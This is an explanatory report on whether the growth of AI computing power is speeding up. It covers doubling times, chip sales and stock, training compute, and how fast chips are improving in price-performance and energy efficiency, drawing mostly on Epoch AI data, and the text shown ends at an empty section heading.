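# Whether AI compute will keep doubling faster, and what a one-month or one-week doubling would require

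## What is being doubled, and how growth rates add up

In the AI industry, "compute" means computing power. It covers both the capacity of the chips that run AI models and the amount of arithmetic those chips perform. Developers need compute to train a model, which means setting its internal numbers by processing large amounts of data. They also need it to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. The compute that goes into AI has doubled every few months for more than a decade, and some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep falling, perhaps to a month or even a week.

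The latest figures do not suggest that doubling is speeding up. The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months as of November 2026, more slowly than in 2023, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. The dashboard also gives a doubling time of 5.2 months, which does not contradict the first figure because it measures the compute used to train the leading language models.

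### Work and speed, stock and flow

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (such as an addition or a multiplication) on numbers with a decimal point. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a data centre in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* treats FLOP/s as the standard measure of a chip's performance.

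Speeds in FLOP/s are unwieldy numbers, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of what the large chip designers have sold, measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's; 8-bit numbers are now common in AI work. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e. The H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, judging from Epoch AI's published price and performance figures.

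These are theoretical peak speeds. Memory, networking and software determine how much of that peak a chip reaches on a given job, so usable capacity can grow at a different rate from peak capacity. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, doubling every five and a half months. Peak 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold, doubling about every nine months.

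Capacity can also be measured as a stock or a flow. Installed compute is the stock, the total capacity of the AI chips in existence at a given date. New compute is the flow, the capacity of the chips sold in a period such as a quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that cumulative sales reached roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The stock tripled that year, so buyers took about 13 million of the 20 million in 2025. New compute in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024.

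If sales stayed at 13 million a year, the stock would double to 40 million in 18 months, but the next doubling would take three years and the one after that six. If sales instead grew 2.5-fold every year, the stock would grow 2.7-fold in the first year and 2.6-fold in the second, and its annual growth would then approach 2.5-fold. A slowdown in sales therefore takes a year or two to show fully in the stock.

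Even careful sources confuse growth in installed compute with growth in new compute. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total available computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. But it fitted that rate to the H100e sold in each quarter, so the rate describes new compute. An older Epoch AI estimate does measure installed compute, but only for Nvidia's chips. That stock had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every ten months.

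Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Of the 20 million H100e, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. As long as growth is steady, a fixed delay reduces how much compute is running but doesn't change the doubling time. Faster growth does leave a larger share of chips waiting to be installed. A three-month delay leaves a fifth of all chips waiting if the total doubles every nine months, and would leave seven-eighths waiting if it doubled every month.

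Retirements matter much less at present. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, and in a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of the capacity. Epoch AI estimates all these totals, largely from revenues and prices, because chip designers seldom disclose unit sales. Most of the uncertainty ranges in its database span a factor of about two.

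Training compute is also an amount of work, the number of operations used to train one model. It equals the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed the run achieves (utilisation), times the length of the run in seconds. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One H100 at full speed would need about 8,000 years to do that much work. A hundred thousand H100s, at an assumed 40% of their peak speed, would need ten weeks.

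Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute therefore approximates the compute that methods from the reference date would have needed for the same result. If training compute grew fivefold in a year and methods became twice as efficient, effective compute would grow tenfold. Its doubling time would be 3.6 months, compared with 5.2 months for physical compute.

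### From doubling times to yearly growth

A quantity that doubles every T months doubles 12/T times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in that time.

| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.4x |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 2.5x |
| 5.2 months | 2.3 | 5x |
| 3.4 months | 3.5 | about 11.5x |
| 1 month | 12 | 4,096x |
| 1 week | 52 | about 4.5 × 10^15 |

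Shortening the doubling time raises yearly growth much more when the doubling time is already short. Cutting it from nine months to eight raises yearly growth from 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold, a difference within the error of most estimates. Cutting it from one month to three weeks raises yearly growth from about 4,000-fold to about 165,000-fold.

Most of the quantities defined above are products of several factors, so their growth rates multiply and their doublings per year add. New compute, for instance, is the money spent on chips times the chip speed that a dollar buys, known as price-performance. For spending, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports growth of 70% a year in the capital expenditure of five large cloud and internet companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). For price-performance, Epoch AI finds growth of 49% a year since 2023.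 Together, these multiply new compute by 1.70 × 1.49, or about 2.5, each year. That is growth of about 150%, not the 119% that adding the percentages would give. Spending contributes 0.77 doublings a year and price-performance 0.58, for a total of 1.34, or one doubling every nine months. Epoch AI finds the same rate from chip sales since 2024.

The match is a little closer than the precision of the data justifies. Capital expenditure pays for buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for spending on chips alone add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Combined with a 49% rise in price-performance, that 63% increase in spending gives 2.4-fold growth in compute. The 90% confidence interval for growth in price-performance is 36% to 66% a year, and that uncertainty alone allows any doubling time between eight and ten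 months.

Growth in a single year can also differ from the trend. A dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more performance than a dollar spent in 2024, because Nvidia's new Blackwell generation took over the market. Multiplying that improvement by the growth in chip spending implies that new compute grew 3.1-fold in the year, compared with 2.7-fold in the sales estimate. Part of the gap probably arises because the price-performance series weights operations by the length of the numbers involved, while the H100e series counts only 8-bit operations. Growth in new compute equals growth in spending times growth in performance per dollar by definition, so this check can only test whether the separate estimates are consistent, and here they roughly are.

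Training compute can double faster than the supply of chips because it depends on more factors. Epoch AI estimates that the speed of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year and the length of the leading training runs about 1.4-fold. Together these give 2.2-fold growth. For training compute to have grown fivefold a year, the number of chips per run must also have grown about 2.2-fold, which would account for half of the doublings. Epoch AI's own breakdown attributes 40% to 48% of the growth to the number of chips, depending on how many models it includes. Utilisation rose only about 1.1-fold a year in a small sample of 22 models.

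Some of these factors can add to growth only temporarily. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, and expects the leading runs to reach that length around 2027. A developer's share of the world's chips cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI considers a case where the two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world total.

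Very short doubling times for one use of compute are therefore weak evidence about compute as a whole. According to Epoch AI, spending by OpenAI's own researchers on coding agents, valued at the company's list prices, has recently doubled about every month. Such a use can grow by displacing other work on existing chips. The same applies, less strongly, to the largest single data centre, whose record capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That capacity can grow faster than total compute if builders put a larger share of the year's chips in one place.

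### A doubling time that shrinks

Growth with a constant doubling time is already exponential. Each doubling adds twice as much as the one before, so the curve on an ordinary graph steepens every year even though the percentage growth rate stays the same. The claim that the doubling time keeps shortening is stronger, because it means the percentage growth rate is also rising.

Suppose new compute starts with a doubling time of nine months and each doubling takes 80% as long as the last, so the doublings take 9 months, then 7.2, then 5.8, and so on. The first n doublings take a total of 45 × (1 − 0.8^n) months.

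| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Length of the next doubling | New compute, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 months | 1 |
| 5 | 30.2 | 2.9 months | 32 |
| 10 | 40.2 | just under 1 month | 1,024 |
| 17 | 44.0 | 6 days | about 131,000 |
| 30 | 44.9 | 8 hours | about 1.1 billion |

If the first doubling takes 9 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the doubling time falls to one month after about 40 months and to one week within another four months. The total time never passes 45 months, because the doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 9 / (1 − 0.8). The formula therefore gives infinitely many doublings by month 45, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

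Growth looks fairly moderate for most of the curve. After 30 months, new compute has grown 32-fold, compared with tenfold under a constant nine-month doubling time. After 40 months, it has grown 1,024-fold, compared with 22-fold. An analyst with a few years of data and ordinary measurement error could easily fail to distinguish a shrinking doubling time from a constant one until quite late.

The dates depend heavily on the assumed ratio. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, the end date moves to 90 months, and one-month doubling arrives after about 80 months and 21 doublings. By then new compute has grown about two-million-fold, compared with a thousandfold on the 80% curve. Slower shrinkage therefore delays the one-month doubling and makes it much harder to achieve, because it starts from a larger base.

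It also matters whether the doubling time shrinks with each doubling or with each year. If it falls by 20% a year, it never reaches zero, so there is no end date. Starting from nine months, it takes nearly ten years and about 48 doublings to reach one month. Forecasts of ever shorter doubling times often leave this unclear, although the difference over a decade is enormous.

No physical quantity can follow the 80% curve to its end, since a finite number of factories cannot ship an infinite number of chips. The curve has to break before month 45, and in practice well before, because by the thirtieth doubling the industry would have to double its output overnight. Growth could still continue after the break. Better software or automated factories might shorten the doubling time for a while, and it could then level off at six months, or at three, with growth continuing at a constant rate.

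## Whether the doubling time has been getting shorter

The doubling time for AI compute has clearly shortened only once on record, around 2010. Since then, the compute used in leading training runs has doubled every five or six months, and the best evidence suggests that growth in the largest runs slowed after 2018. Detailed figures for new compute go back only to 2022, and the fastest growth since then was in 2023.

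### The break around 2010

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues compiled a history of AI training runs in 2022. They found that the compute used to train AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The earlier pace was close to what better chips alone would have provided, since under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. To reach the later pace, developers also had to buy more chips and run them for longer.

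This change is the main historical evidence for the idea that doubling times keep shrinking. Epoch AI noted in a 2024 analysis that growth might have been accelerating smoothly over the long run. But two constant growth rates with a step between them fit the whole record about as well as a smooth curve with a rising growth rate. The years since 2010 are the better test, because a smooth acceleration should have continued through them.

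In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compared with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, this made it look as if the doubling time had been getting shorter and might keep doing so.

Later work found slower growth over the same period. Two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, probably account for part of the difference. They used far more compute than other systems of their time, mostly to simulate games. When Epoch AI included them in its series, growth looked faster before their release and slower after it. Both appeared in 2017, near the end of the period OpenAI studied, so they would have made OpenAI's trend steeper too.

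### A direct test for acceleration

In the 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted four kinds of curve to the training compute of models released between 2010 and May 2024. The simplest was a plain exponential, which has a constant doubling time. The second was an exponential whose growth rate could change once, and the third could also jump to a new level. The fourth was a hyperbola, whose doubling time shrinks continuously towards zero, as in the 80% example above.

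Extra parameters let a curve follow the data more closely, even when they only capture noise. Epoch AI therefore compared the curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. It then repeated the fits on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how often the ranking changed.

It ran the test on several groups of models. "Notable" models are those with more than 1,000 citations, a record result on a well-known benchmark, historical importance or heavy use. "Frontier" models are those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out.

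| Group of models | Growth a year over the whole period (90% interval) | Pattern that fits best | Resamples in which the hyperbola beat the plain exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable, 2010–2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) | Constant growth | 24% |
| Frontier, 2010–2024, without the two AlphaGo systems | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | Slower growth after 2018 | 0% |
| Notable language models, 2017–2024 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2) | Constant growth | 0% |
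| Ten largest language models at each date, 2017–2024 | 10x (8.3–12) | Slower growth after mid-2020 | 0% |

For notable models, the test was inconclusive, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration. The plain exponential had the best BIC score, but the hyperbola came close and was marginally better at predicting models that Epoch AI had left out of the fit, with an average squared error of 3.24 compared with 3.27. In the curve with one change of rate, growth was about 5.6-fold a year after December 2018, but the 90% interval for the date of the change ran from 2013 to 2023, and the interval for the later growth rate ran from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold.

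The result was much clearer for the frontier models. The hyperbola fitted them considerably worse than the plain exponential, and a curve with one change of rate fitted best in every resample. In that curve, growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year after 2018 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). Including the AlphaGo systems lowered the later rate to 3.3-fold. Andrew Lohn had already found slower growth at the frontier after about 2017 when he analysed Epoch AI's data in 2023.

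Forecasts of ever faster doubling are usually about the largest systems, so the frontier result is more relevant to them. The group of notable models also includes many small ones, and its average can shift when different kinds of project enter the database.

Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that growth slowed because developers began to need larger clusters of chips. Before 2018, most experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly on modest clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. The size and date of the slowdown both depend on how Epoch AI treats outliers.

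Growth can look exceptionally fast while a field catches up, as it did with language models. From mid-2017, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year, doubling every 3.7 months, but it started from a low base. Around the time of GPT-3 in 2020, the largest language models matched the training compute of the leading systems in other branches of AI. From then until May 2024, the training compute of the top ten language models grew about fivefold a year, with an interval from 3.1 to 7.3.

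A few years of data provide very little evidence about any recent change in the doubling time. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch AI estimated that compute grew 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. Those limits correspond to doubling times of about 20 months and 3.4 months. Even with more than two years of new models, the estimate is therefore consistent with both the pace from before 2010 and the pace OpenAI reported in 2018.

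### Training runs since 2020

Epoch AI currently estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, or a doubling time of between 4.6 and 6 months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports 4.1-fold growth a year for notable AI models since 2010, the same rate as in the 2024 analysis.

The models that set successive records for training compute give a rougher check. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 (May 2020), 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 (July 2025). Compute doubled every 5.5 months between the first two and every six months between the last two. The Grok 4 figure is disputed, though. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives outside estimates ranging from about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. With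 that range, the doubling time since GPT-4 could be from 5 to 12 months.

Developers of closed models seldom disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI says it has limited data on the leading ones after early 2025. Grok 4's training run was still the largest known in 2026. The fivefold trend is therefore based mainly on models more than a year old, and nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether it still holds.

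GPT-5 broke the pattern. Each earlier major GPT release had used roughly 100 times the compute of its predecessor, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the series. Instead, it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by Transformer. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

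Part of the reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He estimated that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve users and run experiments.

The company also had a cheaper option. Developers had learned to improve existing models through reasoning training, in which a model practises working through problems step by step. For a time, this brought similar gains at a small fraction of the cost. But the compute used for reasoning training was growing so fast that Epoch AI's researchers did not expect the pace to last much more than a year.

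You called a tenfold annual increase in computing capacity unrealistic and a fivefold increase ambitious, and he did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If total training compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached that level around the end of 2025. Grok 4's total includes later stages of training as well as pretraining, but the gap between the dates still gives some reason to suspect that the biggest runs have fallen behind the trend.

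### New and installed compute

Chip sales measure the world's compute more directly but cover a much shorter period. Epoch AI finds that new compute grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The doubling time has therefore lengthened from under five months to about nine.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026 show the same change. The totals below cover only Nvidia and Google, because figures for the other designers start in 2024.

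| Quarter | New compute from Nvidia and Google (H100e) | Growth on the same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 91,000 | no comparable figure |
| Q4 2023 | 534,000 | 5.9x |
| Q4 2024 | 1.5 million | 2.9x |
| Q3 2025 | 3.2 million | 3.1x |

Nvidia's part of this series barely grew during 2022, from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. Then ChatGPT set off a rush for the new H100, and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI, before their growth settled at about 70% a year. At the end of 2023, an analyst with two years of data would have seen the doubling time fall from several years to less than five months. Extending that trend would have produced a forecast that was far too high.

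The surge also explains why Epoch AI's published doubling time rose from seven months to nine during 2026. For the January estimate, Epoch fitted a single exponential to every quarter since the start of 2022, which spread the growth of 2023 over the whole period. This gave 3.3-fold growth a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. For the October estimate, Epoch treated 2023 separately. Most of the difference therefore comes from the choice of starting date, and it doesn't indicate a sharp slowdown in 2026.

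Growth in AI compute may have slowed slightly. Epoch AI reports some evidence that it has continued to slow since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, its next generation, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. A strong launch could raise the next few growth estimates.

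The computing capacity that one supplier ships can still double within three months. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which makes TPU chips with Google, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. It shipped about 65% more chips, and a larger share of them were a faster model. By comparison, the capacity measured in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* grew 2.6-fold over the latest full year.

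Installed compute is somewhat better evidence that the doubling time has been getting shorter. Epoch AI's quarterly totals for Nvidia chips imply that the stock grew 2.1- to 2.6-fold in each year from 2019 to 2022. Growth fell to 1.7-fold in 2023 and rose to 2.7-fold in 2024, as the H100 generation went from a third of the total to more than three-quarters. The stock of all AI chips then roughly tripled in 2025. By these figures, the doubling time fell from about ten months to under eight, although the 2025 figure includes suppliers other than Nvidia.

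The stock's doubling time has shortened mostly because sales surged, and a surge takes a year or two to have its full effect on the stock's growth rate. If sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time will lengthen again to about nine months.

The largest single data centre has grown faster than total sales. But Epoch AI bases the seven-month doubling time (3.3-fold growth a year) on only ten record-setting observations. When it varied the estimated capacities and opening dates within their likely errors, growth ranged from 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year. (The record for electrical power, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports, has doubled every ten months.)

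Plans for the next few years do not suggest shorter doublings. The largest site now is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with about 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI expects no site to exceed it by much until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, which would mean that the capacity of the largest site doubles about every 11 months from November 2026. Epoch AI has reviewed the known projects and considers growth faster than the present trend unlikely through 2028.

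### Why training compute outgrew the supply of chips

Compute for the leading training run grew about fivefold a year, while the stock of Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold. Relative to the stock, the leading run therefore grew about 2.2-fold a year, or about 50-fold over five years.

Longer runs raised training compute about 1.4-fold a year, and better utilisation raised it about 1.1-fold. The share of the world's chips in the largest run must also have grown about 1.4-fold a year to account for the remaining gap. This split is rough, since some leading models train on Google's chips, but it shows how training compute could have a constant doubling time even if the doubling time for chips was much longer.

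The larger share was possible because the leading laboratories acquired chips faster than everyone else and could move them between uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a final training run could expand by taking over some of that compute.

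Longer runs and a rising share of the world's chips can add to the growth of training compute only for a limited time. Once both reach their limits, training compute can grow only as fast as installed compute and utilisation allow. At current rates, its doubling time would then lengthen from about five months to eight or nine.

### A use of compute that doubled every month

The one recent case of monthly doubling is the value of the work that OpenAI's researchers assign to coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own. Epoch AI estimated this using fits that let the growth rate change partway through the period.

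OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the underlying figures. At the start of the year, the median member of its research organisation used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median member used more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

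Growth was uneven. According to the software developer Simon Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart, the median was close to zero in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. It stayed flat into July, then climbed to about $600 in late August. The median doubled about every six weeks from April to late August, and in less than three weeks during the final climb. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

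Because these figures use list prices, a switch to a more expensive model raises them even if the chips do no more work. The data also leave out some use, and OpenAI counts research managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. Compute may therefore have grown more slowly than these figures, or possibly faster if prices fell.

The agents' compute could have doubled every month without OpenAI's total capacity doubling. Suppose that the research organisation has 2,000 members, a number chosen only for illustration, and that each uses the agents for an average of $2,000 a day at list prices, for a total of $4 million a day. According to Epoch AI, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, or about $137 million a day. The agents would account for about 3% of that spending, and probably for less of the actual compute,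 since list prices normally include a margin.

If this use doubled every month while OpenAI's total capacity doubled every six months, the agents' share of that capacity would rise from 3% to about 10% in two months and 30% in four. After six months, they would need almost all of the company's chips. Agent use could then grow no faster than OpenAI's capacity, however useful the agents were.

Chips can move between uses quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs running reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. OpenAI says that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A chart of either group alone would show a large change, although the total hardly changed.

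### How earlier forecasts fared

Some observers doubted in 2018 that OpenAI's 3.4-month trend could last. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the finding could as easily be a reason for pessimism about AI progress. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought. Such rapid growth would also end sooner. He cited Ryan Carey's argument that the trend would reach physical and financial limits within the decade.

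Garfinkel was right about the growth rate. If the largest training run had kept doubling every 3.4 months after GPT-3 in May 2020, it would have reached about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by March 2023, 14 times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out that month. By December 2023 it would have reached about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 35 times the estimate for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model at the time.

He also expected AI progress to slow down fairly soon if compute was its main driver and nothing else changed, but it did not slow. The best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Ways of improving models that need less compute, including the reasoning training behind GPT-5, made up for the slower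 growth in compute.

Extrapolating at a slower, constant growth rate has predicted training compute much better. Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3's training compute at four- and fivefold growth a year, which gave 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023 and 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP for December 2023. Its estimates for GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 FLOP) and Gemini Ultra (5 × 10^25 FLOP) fall within those ranges.

That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Epoch AI chose the growth rates using data that included the later models. A forecaster in 2020 with only the data from before June would have estimated 3.2-fold growth for notable models or 6.9-fold for frontier models, and so would have expected the largest run of March 2023 to use between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is wide, but it includes GPT-4 without assuming any change in the doubling time.

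## How fast chips become cheaper and more efficient

Better chips account for a little under half of the recent growth in new compute. Over longer periods, chips have probably improved more slowly than they have since 2023. Unless spending grew faster, chips would have to improve several times faster to bring the overall doubling time down to three months.

### Where the speed comes from

Nvidia's flagship chip became about 100 times faster between the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022. The H100 cost six times as much and did 17 times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI. The number of transistors rose about fivefold, from 15 billion to 80 billion, and moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubled the speed. The remaining tenfold gain came mostly from design, especially circuits for multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in an AI model.

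Transistor counts will be hard to raise at the same pace. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that the H100's transistors sit about 100 nanometres apart. The most advanced factories can pack them more tightly, with gates (the parts that switch a transistor on and off) about 48 nanometres apart. In the industry's 2022 roadmap, that distance falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, a chip of a given area would hold 1.6 times as many, which is less than one doubling in 15 years. Ho and colleagues think the roadmap is pessimistic, because physics seems to allow transistors between 2.5 and 15 nanometres wide. Designers can also add transistors by joining several pieces of silicon in one package, but then they pay for more silicon.

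Specialised circuits have already made chips much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units runs about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the precision accounts for about a factor of two, so the matrix units themselves contribute about a factor of five.

The H100's layout gives a rough idea of how much chips could still gain from specialisation. Ho and colleagues estimate that it has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, and that at least a third of them probably serve that kind of arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Counting only that third, the overhead is about tenfold, or a little over three doublings. No useful chip could remove all of it, because the multipliers need control circuits and nearby storage.

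New designs also lose some of their advantage when a job needs many chips. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compared five new kinds of AI accelerator with three GPU platforms, using measurements as well as specifications. It reports that Cerebras processors, each of which fills a whole silicon wafer, used less energy for work that fit on one wafer, but the benefit was less clear at larger scale.

Chips can gain little more speed from lower precision. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, a gain of four- to eightfold. In the data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, speed per dollar rose 36% a year between 2019 and March 2025 for 16-bit arithmetic, and 51% a year when each machine was counted at its highest speed in any format. The difference implies that lower precision added about 11% a year, or nearly one doubling over the period.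 Moving all remaining 8-bit work to 4 bits would add one more doubling, and going from 4 bits to a single bit would add only two more.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's hardware study found that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which data reaches the processor) took about four years to double. Over a decade, those rates multiply speed by 20 and bandwidth by only about five. Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025) analyse the consequence in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* with an extended version of the "roofline" model. In the basic model, a chip's attainable speed is either its peak speed or its memory bandwidth times the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches, whichever is lower, so faster arithmetic doesn't help with a job that does few operations per byte.

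Fetching data also takes far more energy than computing with it. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and reading a single bit from memory takes about five, so fetching one 16-bit number uses as much energy as about 500 operations on it. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* examined 13 ways to cut inference costs, including packaging that places more memory beside the processor. Such packaging is probably where chips have the most room to improve, but nobody has a firm estimate of how many doublings remain there.

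### Speed per dollar

Faster chips also cost more and draw more power. In the supercomputer data, 16-bit speed per chip grew 60% a year, but hardware cost per chip grew by about a fifth, so a dollar bought only 36% more speed each year.

For its newer price-performance series, Epoch AI divides the combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It measures speed as operations per second multiplied by bits per operation, so doubling a chip's operations per second by halving its precision does not count as an improvement. A dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025.

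Price-performance grew by an average of 49% a year, but unevenly. It grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while the H100 dominated sales, and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Blackwell's share of the spending that Epoch AI tracks rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. The GB300, the faster Blackwell model, offers 2.3 times as much speed per dollar as the H100 at its 2025 price.

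That jump was mostly over by the end of 2025. By then, the average dollar already bought as much speed as a dollar spent on a GB300, so moving the remaining purchases to Blackwell would hardly raise the average. Another large rise requires a new generation of chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, or lower prices.

Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much speed per dollar as the GB300 in Epoch AI's data, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 1.9 times as much. But Epoch AI counts what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners for these chips, whereas the price of a GB300 includes Nvidia's large profit margin. A large-scale switch to custom chips, or a price cut by Nvidia, could add about one doubling, but only once, because a margin cannot stay below zero for long.

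Progress looks slower when measured across several chip generations. According to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown about 32% a year. The 49% figure probably overstates the long-run pace, because it covers three years with only one change of generation and ends just as buyers had completed that change.

A comparison of individual chips suggests the opposite. The GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did nine years earlier, which is also an increase of 49% a year. But the P100 had no specialised matrix units, and adding them was a one-time improvement.

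Price-performance could therefore plausibly grow 30% to 50% a year over the next few years. Over a decade, the lower rate would multiply the computing speed a dollar buys by 14 and the higher rate by 58. Neither rate would shorten the doubling time for new compute. If spending kept growing 70% a year and price-performance grew 30%, new compute would double every ten and a half months instead of every nine.

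### Operations per joule

Energy efficiency has improved at about the same rate as price-performance, so a dollar's worth of chips draws roughly as much power as it did before. Epoch AI's overview gives two inconsistent figures for the efficiency improvement in leading chips, 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years. Growth of 40% a year would double efficiency in 2.1 years, and a doubling every 2.7 years is growth of 29% a year.

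The 2.7-year figure probably comes from an older estimate. Ho and colleagues cited the same number in 2023 for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic over the previous 15 years, and for processors in general since 2000. More recent evidence suggests slightly faster progress. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of 32% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found an improvement of 34% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, with a 90% interval of 25% to 43%, and 51% a year using each machine's highest speed in any format.

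At a fixed precision, efficiency has grown by about a third each year, doubling every 2.4 years. The 40% figure is plausible for a period in which chips also moved to number formats with fewer bits, but it would be too optimistic as a forecast because few bits are left to cut.

### What peak speed leaves out

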